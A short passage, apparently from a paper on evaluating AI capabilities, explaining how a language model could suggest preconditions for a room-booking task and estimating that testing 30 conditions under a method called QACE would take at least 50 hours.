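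An assessor could ask a language model to suggest conditions for booking a room, such as "the user is logged in" or "the card has not expired", and then test which ones matter. A wrong suggestion would waste tests without making the description false, but a condition that the model failed to suggest would still be missing from the description. QACE requires at least ten attempts per predicate, so 30 suggested conditions would need at least 300 attempts. At ten minutes per attempt, describing a single capability would take at least 50 hours of running time, and the provider could update the model before the assessor had finished.
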